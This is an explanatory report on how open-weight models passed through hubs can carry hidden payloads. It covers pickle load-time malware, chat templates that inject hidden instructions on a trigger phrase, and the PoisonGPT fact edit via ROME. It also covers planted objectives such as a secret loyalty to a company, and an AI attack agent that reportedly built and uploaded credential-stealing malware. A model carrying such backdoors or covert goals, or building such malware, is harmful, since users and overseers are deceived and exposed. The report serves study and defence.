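# Model hubs and third-party fine-tunes of open-weight models as a way to plant hidden objectives

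## What is a model hub, and what can change between a model's maker and its user?

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict how a piece of text continues. Training sets the numbers. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter what is called an open-weight model.

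Most open-weight models reach their users through a model hub, a website that hosts and distributes models from many parties. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models, according to the company of the same name that runs it. Each model sits in a repository, a version-controlled folder that holds the weights, some settings files and a description called the model card. Anyone can upload a model, as the research group EleutherAI noted in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

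A hub carries many altered copies of the same few original models. People retrain a model for a new purpose, shrink it to run on a smaller machine, or blend it with another model, and then publish the result. A user who downloads such a copy trusts everyone who worked on it, often without knowing who they are. One of those people might try to secretly give the model a goal of its own, though most of what security researchers have found on hubs so far is other kinds of problems.

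### From Alibaba to a user's own machine

The Chinese technology company Alibaba, for example, makes an open-weight model called Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 27 billion weights. Like other chat models, it began as a "base" model that learned to continue text from a huge corpus, and Alibaba then trained it on conversations. At this stage Alibaba controls the training data, the weights and the settings. A user who downloads the model from Alibaba's own repository sees the company's name on the page and has to trust Alibaba and the hub.

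Next, a Hugging Face user with the account name Jackrong made a fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B called Qwopus3.8-27B-Flash. A fine-tune is an existing model that someone has trained further on new data. This training can add a skill, change the tone or stop the model from refusing certain requests, and in principle it can change every weight in the model. Whoever makes a fine-tune also writes its model card and can replace any of the files distributed with it.

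At this point, the user sees a new name, a description and usually a link to the parent model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders enter the parent in a field of the model card, and the hub then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version, unless the uploader has stated that too. On a hub, uploaders largely declare a model's lineage, the record of which models it came from, themselves.

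Jackrong could have published an adapter instead. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour when the two are loaded together. In LoRA, the most common kind, the base weights stay unchanged. For a given table of weights W, the adapter supplies two much thinner tables, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one percent of the 16.8 million in W. Users can receive an adapter as a separate file, but its author can also fuse it with the base model first. Ollama, the maker of a popular program for running models locally, documents how to load these fused models. The user of a fused model sees one set of weights, with no sign of where the adapter was added.

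A merge is a model made by combining the weights of two or more others. In the simplest version, each new weight is an average of the corresponding weights in the parent models, which works only if the parents have the same shape. Merging needs no training data and little computing power, so a person can merge two models knowing very little about how either came to behave as it does.

A model can go through several of these steps in sequence. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees of models on Hugging Face from their declared parents. The tree of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, held 146 derivatives and spanned five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, and the rest descended from just two of those eighteen, so most were built on somebody else's derivative.

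At full precision, Qwopus takes up 51.8 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), too much for a home graphics card. A second stranger, BennyDaBall, offers an 18.34 GiB quantized copy in *Qwopus3.8 27B Flash NVFP4*. Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits. Most weights in this copy take four bits instead of sixteen. Four bits allow only sixteen codes, so the conversion rounds each weight to the nearest available value and stores scale factors that stretch those values to fit the range of the original weights. The copy loses a little quality but fits on one card.

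Honest quantization involves no training, and BennyDaBall writes that this repository changed only storage and precision, so the behaviour comes from Jackrong's fine-tune. Nothing suggests otherwise. But someone who quantizes a model has the whole model and could retrain it before shrinking it, or edit the settings packaged with it. This role matters because, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, companies typically release full-precision weights and depend on volunteers for the compressed files that people actually run.

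BennyDaBall's page is unusually thorough in what it lets users check. It lists checksums, which are short fingerprints of each file, along with the exact version of the source model and the conversion recipe. A matching checksum proves that the download is the file BennyDaBall published, but not what BennyDaBall put in it. The recipe is more useful because someone with enough disk space and patience could repeat the conversion and compare results, though a user who wanted a convenient download is not very likely to do that.

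Another uploader, Chungulus, compressed Alibaba's original directly and states in *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* that the result is "not a fine-tune, merge, ablation, alignment change, or chat-template modification". Chungulus also compared the compressed model's answers with the original's and got an average similarity of 0.91 on an automatic measure. The longest test prompt was 73 tokens, the word-sized pieces in which models process text. A comparison like this would catch a botched conversion but would probably miss a behaviour that only an unusual prompt triggers. Because rounding alone changes some of the wording, a small difference in the answers is not evidence of tampering.

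The last link in the chain is the local runtime, the program that opens the file and runs the model. Common ones are llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. Hugging Face lets people download and start a community-made copy in Ollama with one command. Along with the weights, that command can fetch a "system prompt", a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, if the repository's owner has included one. Users can also set a system prompt, or attach an adapter, through Ollama's settings file. Some changes are accidental. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a model behaved oddly, probably because the software linking the hub to Ollama had replaced its long, specific template with a short generic one. The person who made the quantized copy seemed to have done nothing wrong.

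By now four parties have had a chance to change what the model does, and the user is looking at a chat window.

### What is in the download

The format of the weights determines what can happen when the runtime opens them. Pickle is the Python programming language's general method for saving objects, and for years it was the usual way to share model weights. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order while loading, and some of those instructions can call other code. Opening a pickle file can therefore run any code its author chose.

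Hugging Face developed safetensors to remove that danger. A safetensors file has a short header, which describes the tables of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The file has no place for executable content, so loading it cannot run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. Safetensors was the hub's default format by April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

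Both quantized copies above use GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights and settings in a single file, which suits people who run models at home. Hugging Face's *GGUF* lists the many kinds of quantized numbers the format can hold. The settings usually include a chat template.

A chat template is a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The model only continues a sequence of tokens, so the template has to mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Different models use different markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two chat models, both descended from the same Mistral-7B base, that use different markers and would perform much worse with the wrong ones. Each model therefore ships with its own template. Most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and the runtime executes the script every time the user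 sends a message.

### Four things a stranger could plant

People tend to call any of the following a "poisoned" or "malicious" model.

**Code that runs on loading.** A model file in pickle format can contain a program that runs when the file is opened. For example, someone might download what looks like a translation model, and the program inside copies the passwords saved on their computer. This is called a load-time attack, and it works whether or not the file contains a working model. Most of the malicious uploads that security companies have reported on Hugging Face are of this kind.

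**Instructions hidden in the chat template.** Fogel and colleagues built a chat template that gave the model the same text as the clean template unless a developer typed "make it production ready". The template then inserted an extra instruction before the conversation, and the coding assistant added a link to an attacker's script to the web page it was writing, without mentioning it. They did not change the model's weights.

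**A false fact or a triggered behaviour in the weights.** In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, a security company edited a model to give the wrong name for the first man on the moon. A planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition is a backdoor, and the condition is its trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound code until a prompt mentions a certain bank, and then leave a security hole. Fogel and colleagues describe earlier work on "virtual prompt injection", in which fine-tuning made a model act, whenever the trigger appeared, as if an attacker's text came before its input. The template attack above is also a backdoor, but it is outside the weights. The two kinds of backdoor can look the same to the user, but installing a clean template removes only the one in the template.

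A **planted objective** is a goal that someone deliberately and secretly trained into a model and that guides its behaviour across situations. Suppose a model's hidden aim is to advance one company's interests. When a user asks which printer to buy, it favours that company's printers. When summarising the week's news, it plays down the company's lawsuit, and when working as an agent with a budget, it finds reasons to give the company the contract. Nobody had to train each of these acts separately, because the model applies the goal to each new case. A planted objective of covertly serving a particular person or organisation, as in this example, is called a secret loyalty. An emergent objective, by contrast, is a goal that arises from training without anyone intending it.

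The last two kinds are not perfectly distinct, because a model with a thousand narrow habits that all favour one company would look a lot like a model with a goal. A useful test is to put the model in a situation the planter never prepared for, where only a goal would still influence its behaviour. The kinds can also be combined. A trigger could switch on an objective, or a hidden template could instruct the model to favour a company in everything it does. That instruction would have broad effects, but it would still be a line of text that anyone can delete.

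Distinguishing the four matters mostly for weighing evidence. A hundred password-stealing pickle files show that criminals upload to model hubs, but they are little evidence of whether anybody has planted a goal in a model, which takes different skills and serves different ends. Editing a fact about the moon landing is closer to planting a goal, but it still only makes the model answer one question wrongly.

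### Why a safe file format settles only the first

Safetensors stops a file of weights from running code by allowing only numbers and their description in the file. A false fact, a backdoor or a planted objective also consists of numbers, so the format cannot exclude it. A retrained model saves to safetensors exactly as the original did.

The guarantee also covers only the weights file. Some repositories include program code that the model needs, and Checkmarx, a software security company, advises reviewing that code even when the weights are in a safe format. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists malicious adapters and manipulated tokenizers (the components that cut text into tokens) among packaging risks, along with tampered weights and unsafe code.

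With GGUF files, a fix can stop one of the first two kinds of attack without stopping the other. In 2024 a researcher reported that the popular library llama-cpp-python ran chat templates without restrictions, so a template could execute arbitrary code on the user's machine. The maintainers fixed this by limiting what templates can do. Fogel and colleagues stress that a fully patched system is still vulnerable to their own attack, because templates are supposed to add text to prompts.

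### Why nobody can read the weights as they would read code

Templates, at least, are readable. Anyone who extracts one from a GGUF file can compare it line by line with the version the original maker published, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. Their malicious addition took fewer than ten lines, in templates that may run to hundreds, so a casual reader could miss it, but the comparison would show it. Honest people customise templates too, so someone has to read any difference and judge whether it is malicious.

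A reviewer can't read a model's weights the way they can read source code. If a programmer hides a rule in source code to leave a security hole whenever a certain bank comes up, the code has to test for the bank somewhere, and a patient reviewer can find that test. In a language model, the same rule exists as slight shifts in a great many numbers, most of which also contribute to spelling, arithmetic and everything else the model does. A reviewer who opened the file would see billions of entries like 0.0132 and −0.0078, and could not tell from any of them what the model will do.

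If a repository claims to hold an exact copy of a model, comparing its weights with the original's can test the claim, because a single changed number disproves it. The comparison is less useful for fine-tunes, which are supposed to differ from their parent, and for quantized models, in which most of the weights have been rounded. It then shows how far the weights have moved, but training toward a hidden objective can move them in the same way as the advertised training.

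The remaining ways to check a model are to run it and watch what it does, or to use research tools that try to interpret its internal activity. Tests cover only the prompts somebody thought to try, so they can easily miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. A planted objective should be easier to catch in one respect, because it can affect the model's answers to many more prompts. But in each answer, the tester may see only a printer recommendation, which may well be defensible.

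## What did PoisonGPT show?

In July 2023 Mithril Security, a startup that makes privacy tools for AI, published a demonstration called PoisonGPT. Daniel Huynh, its chief executive, and Jade Hardouin, a developer relations engineer, changed one fact in an open-weight model and uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a name that looked like the original maker's. Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023) covered it on 12 July, and MITRE, an American research organisation, later made it a case study in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The experiment was small, and Huynh and Hardouin drew conclusions from it that went beyond what they had tested.

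### One wrong answer about the moon

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin started with GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. They imagined a school that downloads the model to build a history tutor. When a student asks who first set foot on the moon, the tutor names Yuri Gagarin, the first human in space, instead of Neil Armstrong. The tutor then answers another question correctly, so the school has little reason to suspect anything.

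Huynh and Hardouin planted the answer with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published research method. They had to supply only the subject, a short sentence containing it and the new answer, and they needed no training data.

They then uploaded the model to a new repository under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. Only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload under the real name, so the trick depended on users misreading or mistyping it. Huynh and Hardouin called this step optional and thought it easy to defend against. The page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), but it did not mention the false fact.

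Finally, Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen (Hartvigsen, Gabriel et al., 2022), a hate-speech benchmark. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.1%. They concluded that a hub that screened uploads with benchmarks would have let the edited model through.

Hugging Face disabled the repository, but by then people had downloaded the model more than 40 times. Huynh and Hardouin say Hugging Face acted because they had publicly admitted that the model was malicious, so the removal doesn't show that Hugging Face could have found the model on its own. Huynh and Hardouin redirected readers to a copy under the name of their company, Mithril, and Hugging Face continued to list a Mithril version of GPT-J-6B, last updated on 2 July 2023.

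### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME to study where a language model stores facts. A model like GPT-J passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each token separately.

To find out which parts matter, Meng and colleagues ran a model three times on prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". The first run was normal, and in the second they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". In the third they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run, then measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise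 cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised that probability by as much as 8.7 percentage points on average. The feed-forward parts accounted for most of the effect there.

They therefore treated a table of weights, W, in one of these feed-forward parts as a store of facts. Multiplying W by a key k, a list of numbers that represents the subject, gives a value v = Wk, a list of numbers that encodes what the model has learned about that subject. Later layers turn the value into words.

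Editing a fact then means making the store return a new value for one key while disturbing the other keys as little as possible. ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

The symbols mean the following:

- W is the original table and W′ the edited one.
- k∗ is the key of the subject to change, here the first man on the moon. ROME computes it by averaging over several short random texts that end with the subject.
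- v∗ is the new value. ROME searches for a list of numbers that makes the rest of the model give the desired answer, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
- C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that ordinary text produces. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ swaps rows and columns, so it turns a column of numbers into a row.
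- L is the gap between the new value and the current one, v∗ − Wk∗, divided by a single number that makes the edit close the gap exactly.

The formula comes from a standard least-squares problem. Suppose W is the best fit between the old keys K and their values V, meaning that it minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The edited table should minimise the same error, subject to the condition W′k∗ = v∗. Imposing this condition with a Lagrange multiplier L and setting the derivative to zero gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Lk∗ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ gives the update, because C is symmetric, and substituting the update into W′k∗ = v∗ gives L.

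ROME adds a rank-one term, which is one column multiplied by one row. A rank-1 LoRA adapter merged into a single weight matrix of the model has the same form.

For any other key k, the edited table returns Wk + L × ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk). The number in the outer brackets measures how much k overlaps with k∗. If it is zero, the output is still Wk. C⁻¹ shrinks the overlap in directions that ordinary text uses heavily, so the edit has less effect on common keys.

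A toy example shows both the precision of the edit and the problem with it. Let C and W both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that the unedited table W returns every key unchanged. Take k∗ = (1, 0) and v∗ = (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k∗ = (1, 0), the divisor is 1, and L = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The edited table W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Overlap with k∗ | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
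| (1, 0), the target | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), unrelated | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), related | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit gives the target key exactly its new value and leaves the unrelated key's value unchanged, but it unintentionally changes the related key's value by a large amount. If the target is the first man on the moon, the related key might be the second. Keys in a real model have thousands of numbers, so two subjects will usually overlap much less than in this example.

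### How far the edit leaks

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J with 2,000 false facts. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they rephrased the question. They also tested neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct. For example, an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower out of Paris should leave the Louvre there. The edited model gave the true answer the higher probability in 78.9% of these tests, against 83.0% for the unedited model. ROME looked very selective compared with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, which reduced the figure to 10.3%.

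Two months before PoisonGPT, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) had found in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that this test was too easy. They asked the same neighbour questions but put the edited statement in front of each one. This lowered the score of a ROME-edited GPT-J from 0.79 to 0.33, while the unedited model's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.63. In a smaller model edited to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make it complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

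The formula suggests why. The key represents the subject and not the question, so the edited layer returns v∗ whenever the text names the subject, whatever the user asks about it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, found that attention in GPT-J's later layers then concentrates too heavily on the edited subject. When they asked about an unrelated property, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower, the model gave the planted answer an average probability of 48.4% and the right answer 3.3%.

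Huynh and Hardouin wrote that the edited model "operates accurately" on all prompts except the target one. They supported this claim with a correct answer and the ToxiGen score, but the other results make it hard to believe. If a student had asked PoisonGPT in what year the first man landed on the moon, it might well have answered "Yuri Gagarin" again.

ROME edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues explain that a model stores "the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle" separately from "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. PoisonGPT would therefore probably still have connected Neil Armstrong with the moon landing if a student had asked about Armstrong by name. A teacher could have found the contradiction quickly, but only if they already suspected the model's answers about the moon landing.

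### The wrong benchmark

*ToxiGen* tests whether a model can tell hateful statements from harmless ones, using more than 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups. Nobody would expect a model to get worse at this because it names the wrong person as the first man on the moon. The 0.1% difference shows that the edit did not badly damage the model, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a benchmark could catch a false fact.

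A general-knowledge benchmark would have been a fairer test, but it would probably have missed the edit too, since one extra wrong answer in 10,000 questions lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin were therefore likely right that average scores can't rule out a narrow change, though their experiment doesn't show this.

The upload was named GPT-J-6B, so comparing it with EleutherAI's public weights would have revealed the tampering. An attacker could avoid this by calling the model a fine-tune, but would then have to give users a reason to want it.

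### The advertisement

Huynh and Hardouin's post also promoted AICert, a tool that Mithril was building to prove which data and code produced a model. The company created the tool's public code repository (Mithril Security, *AICert*, 2023) on 4 July, two days after it last updated the edited model. Vice described PoisonGPT as a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt".

Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content broke the hub's rules. Tousignant said that Mithril's framing served "as an advertisement for their company", and that Mithril had really shown how little outsiders can learn about a model's training data. Tousignant also thought that Hugging Face's existing procedures would limit the reach of such an upload. But the company agreed with its critics on the main technical point, that the best current ways of examining models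 can miss important behaviour.

Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but had not told it about the plan. Huynh defended this to Vice by saying that the model was weak and, apart from what it said about the moon landing, essentially the same as the original. Huynh was "pretty sure" that the people who downloaded it knew what it was, but conceded that more coordination would have been useful. This defence is hard to reconcile with the post's warning of poisoned models "shaking entire democracies". That scenario required a state or a large organisation to push a corrupted model to the top of a public leaderboard, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could.

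Others can check the demonstration despite the commercial motive, because ROME was public and Huynh and Hardouin shared their code so that the edit could be repeated. The motive matters more when judging the remedy they proposed, a cryptographic record made during training. They argued that publishing a model's data and training code would not prove where its weights came from, because randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to retrain a model and get identical weights. Retraining a large model would often cost too much anyway.

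About a year later the company released such a tool, called AICert. Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* describes it as using a virtual security chip to bind a model to its training data and process. Mithril Security itself calls AICert "not a silver bullet", since it proves only where a model came from. Somebody still has to inspect the data and the code, because a model trained on false information could have a valid certificate. Few developers seem to have taken an interest. In May 2025 the repository had 15 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and its last code change was from June 2024.

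A less ambitious tool might be enough against an impostor like EleuterAI. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes that publishers sign the models they upload to hubs. A user could then check that a file came from EleutherAI, though not how the model was trained. The user would still have to check that the signer was EleutherAI, because EleuterAI could sign its models too.

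### A fact is not a goal

The edit that produced PoisonGPT added a false fact, but no trigger or objective. It would not have made the model favour Soviet rockets if a user had asked it to compare them with American ones.

A planted fact can lead a model to make other false claims that the attacker didn't specify. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie's field was medicine, the model also said that Curie worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. But these claims were all about Curie. An attacker who wanted the model to promote Soviet achievements in general would have to plant many facts, and ROME edits one at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, can plant thousands, which could make effective propaganda without giving the model any aim.

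Some researchers have used editing to change more than facts. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editing methods to moral judgements, mainly in GPT-2 XL, using the description of an action where a factual edit would use a subject. This is closer to changing a model's values, but each edit still changes a stored answer about one action. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier work that used editing to plant backdoors and bias, and to bypass models' safety training. Those attacks are more serious than PoisonGPT, but none of them gives a model a goal.

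### Finding and undoing an edit

Detection has improved a good deal since 2023, at least for edits like this one. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced classifiers that use a model's internal activity and output probabilities to judge whether someone has edited a given fact. They were reliable on two models and four editing methods, but a person has to supply the fact to check. The school in Huynh and Hardouin's story would already have had to suspect that the model's information about the moon landing had been edited. The paper left the problem of detecting whether a model contains any edits at all for future work.

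Youssef and colleagues removed that requirement by examining the weights. They reasoned that a planted answer must be very prominent in the edited table to beat the true one. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits a table into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. In GPT-J, the largest piece strongly resembled the change ROME had made, with a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. Deleting the 14 largest pieces restored the model's original next word in 80% of cases and left the planted answer in only 2.3%. They did this without the original weights or any hint about the edited fact. The method worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B, a more recent model, where at best it restored 63% of the original answers and left about a quarter of the planted ones.

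They could also read the planted answer out of the weights. They trained part of a model on 600 edited tables to produce the planted answer from the table alone, with a fixed, meaningless input in place of a question. It was right for 97.6% of new GPT-J edits, and for 94.4% when the kind of fact was absent from its training. A tool like this might have found Gagarin's name in PoisonGPT without anyone having to ask the model about the moon.

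A rougher result from Youssef and colleagues is probably the most useful for a hub. They deleted between zero and fifteen of the largest pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for ordinary Wikipedia text. GPT-J averaged 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with the original weights. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 against 1.36. A hub could run this test without suspecting any particular fact, but it would also have to avoid flagging every honest correction. Red Hat, a software company, began a project called *LLM Forensics* with Brno University of Technology in 2025, citing PoisonGPT as a motive. One of the project's aims is to distinguish malicious edits from legitimate changes.

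*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a classifier found ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy, but that such classifiers need training for each editing method and do not transfer well to new ones. *Position* (2025) notes particular trouble with editors that use a second neural network to compute the change. The 2026 benchmark also describes edits to weights as difficult to reverse without the original model. That seems too pessimistic for a single ROME edit in GPT-J, given Youssef and colleagues' results, but it fits their Qwen results better.

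Reversal gets harder when a model also contains edits that its owner wants to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted 100 facts and then tried to undo 50 of them without the original model. With ROME edits in Llama 3, the model went back to its original next word for 76% of the targeted facts and kept the edited word for 84% of the others. Their method needs a list of the facts to undo, so someone has to detect the bad edits first. A PoisonGPT user would not have needed such a method, because they could have downloaded the original GPT-J from EleutherAI.

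An attacker who knew about these tools could also use ordinary fine-tuning instead of ROME. In all of Meng and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning made GPT-J prefer the false answer, and it need not leave a prominent rank-one change in the weights. The crude version they tried also made the model wrong about most neighbouring subjects, which an ordinary quiz would have revealed. A more careful attacker would add training examples to keep the model's answers about those subjects correct.

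## What malicious models have been found on Hugging Face?

The public record of malicious models comes mainly from security researchers who scan Hugging Face and publish what they find, because criminals, unlike PoisonGPT's makers, don't disclose what they have done. Since 2024 these researchers have reported roughly 150 malicious repositories. About 100 date from 2024, and most of those were probably researchers' attempts to show that a model file could run code. Most of those from 2026 carried ordinary malware, which steals passwords or uses someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In November 2026 a scan of the whole hub also found five repositories whose chat templates gave the model hidden instructions. None of these cases involves an objective planted in the weights, but the scans could not have detected one.

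### Mostly researchers, 2024 and 2025

In 2024, the software security company JFrog was scanning new uploads several times a day. Its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported an early count of around 100 models with harmful payloads. Most were PyTorch files, which typically use pickle, so the payload ran as soon as someone loaded the model. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary of the findings, about a fifth opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

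JFrog wrote that it had counted only "real, harmful payloads", but the same report says that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and bounty hunters to show that they could run code, for example by opening the calculator on a Mac. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the number of models built to do harm may well have been far below 100.

Even the model that JFrog examined most closely may have been a research experiment. A new user called baller423 had uploaded it, and loading it opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. An account called star23 had uploaded a model with the same payload and a notice telling people not to download it. Some users had reported another of star23's models as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog connected a decoy computer full of fake secrets to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command,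 and the connection dropped after a day. JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible, but objected that researchers should not publish a working attack that contacts a real address.

In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, described two models that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe, and named the technique nullifAI. Each model opened a reverse shell when loaded. The uploader had not copied the name of a popular model, and ReversingLabs thought the files looked like a test of a new way to get past the scanner. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report, according to the *nullifAI* entry in a catalogue of attacks from CNCF, an industry foundation.

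Some uploads were real attacks rather than experiments. Peles's *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* describes a cryptocurrency miner installed by a fake copy of a model that people were eager to try. The security company Rapid7 found pickle files on the hub that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control a computer remotely.

### Passwords and cryptocurrency, 2026

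In March 2026 an account called LQCTestingSpace published what looked like a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository held no real weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The repository had 108 downloads in three days. The account's name suggests a test, but whoever controlled the server could have run commands on any machine that connected to it.

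The fake OpenAI repository that appeared in May is much less ambiguous. OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter, and someone copied its model card almost word for word into a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake page, unlike the original, told users to download everything and run a script. The script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, that command led to a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the command was stored on another website, the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository.

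HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified the malicious code on 7 May. The repository had reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads, in less than 18 hours. Hugging Face then removed it. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories from April, under another account. One was called Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged-GGUF and another advertised an "uncensored" model. These names resemble those that volunteers give to their merges and quantized copies, so the attacker apparently expected people to trust a stranger's derivative as readily as a famous company's release.

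A larger campaign began in September. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the company Pluto Security traced 31 repositories to seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards, which are also good for mining cryptocurrency. The attacker relied on a legitimate feature of Hugging Face's Transformers library, the trust_remote_code setting, which allows models that need their own program code to run it. With the setting on, the malicious code ran before any weights had loaded. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, examined this feature on five platforms and called the execution of untrusted code during loading a critical security concern.

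The most popular of the 31 repositories, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a mining program, disguised it as a normal part of Linux and deleted any rival miners it found. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the linked accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security attributed the campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, but could not identify the person.

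On 24 November, a fake Llama model that stole credentials appeared on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an attack agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model under the direction of a person JFrog could not identify. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test triggered the malware, which copied the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. The leaked data showed that the agent was running a phishing server, so its operator was probably not a well-meaning researcher.

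Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a fake Mistral model that had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Nine only tested how a loading program handled malformed files, and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### A scan of the whole hub

These discoveries don't show how common malicious models are, because nobody reports how many harmless ones they looked at. The best attempt at a rate comes from Düzgün (2026), who publishes as Malspark and scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

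Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports that Düzgün checked them alone, using software that requested only the header and the end of each file because the GGUF repositories contained 2.56 petabytes of weights. The software also examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün then reviewed the suspicious results by hand and set aside research samples and security tests. Five malicious repositories remained, all with GGUF files, and they had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, had uploaded them.

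Mir2k's two models worked normally but had a Windows trojan attached to the end of each file. A GGUF header lists where each table of weights begins and ends, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those parts, so an attacker can store a whole program after the last table without affecting the model. Düzgün notes that safetensors prevents this because its loader rejects files longer than the header declares.

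A trojan in an ignored part of a file does nothing until something starts it, so Mir2k altered the chat template to get users to start it. The altered template added an instruction, invisible in the chat window, to begin every reply with a particular command. If the user ran the command in a Windows terminal, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

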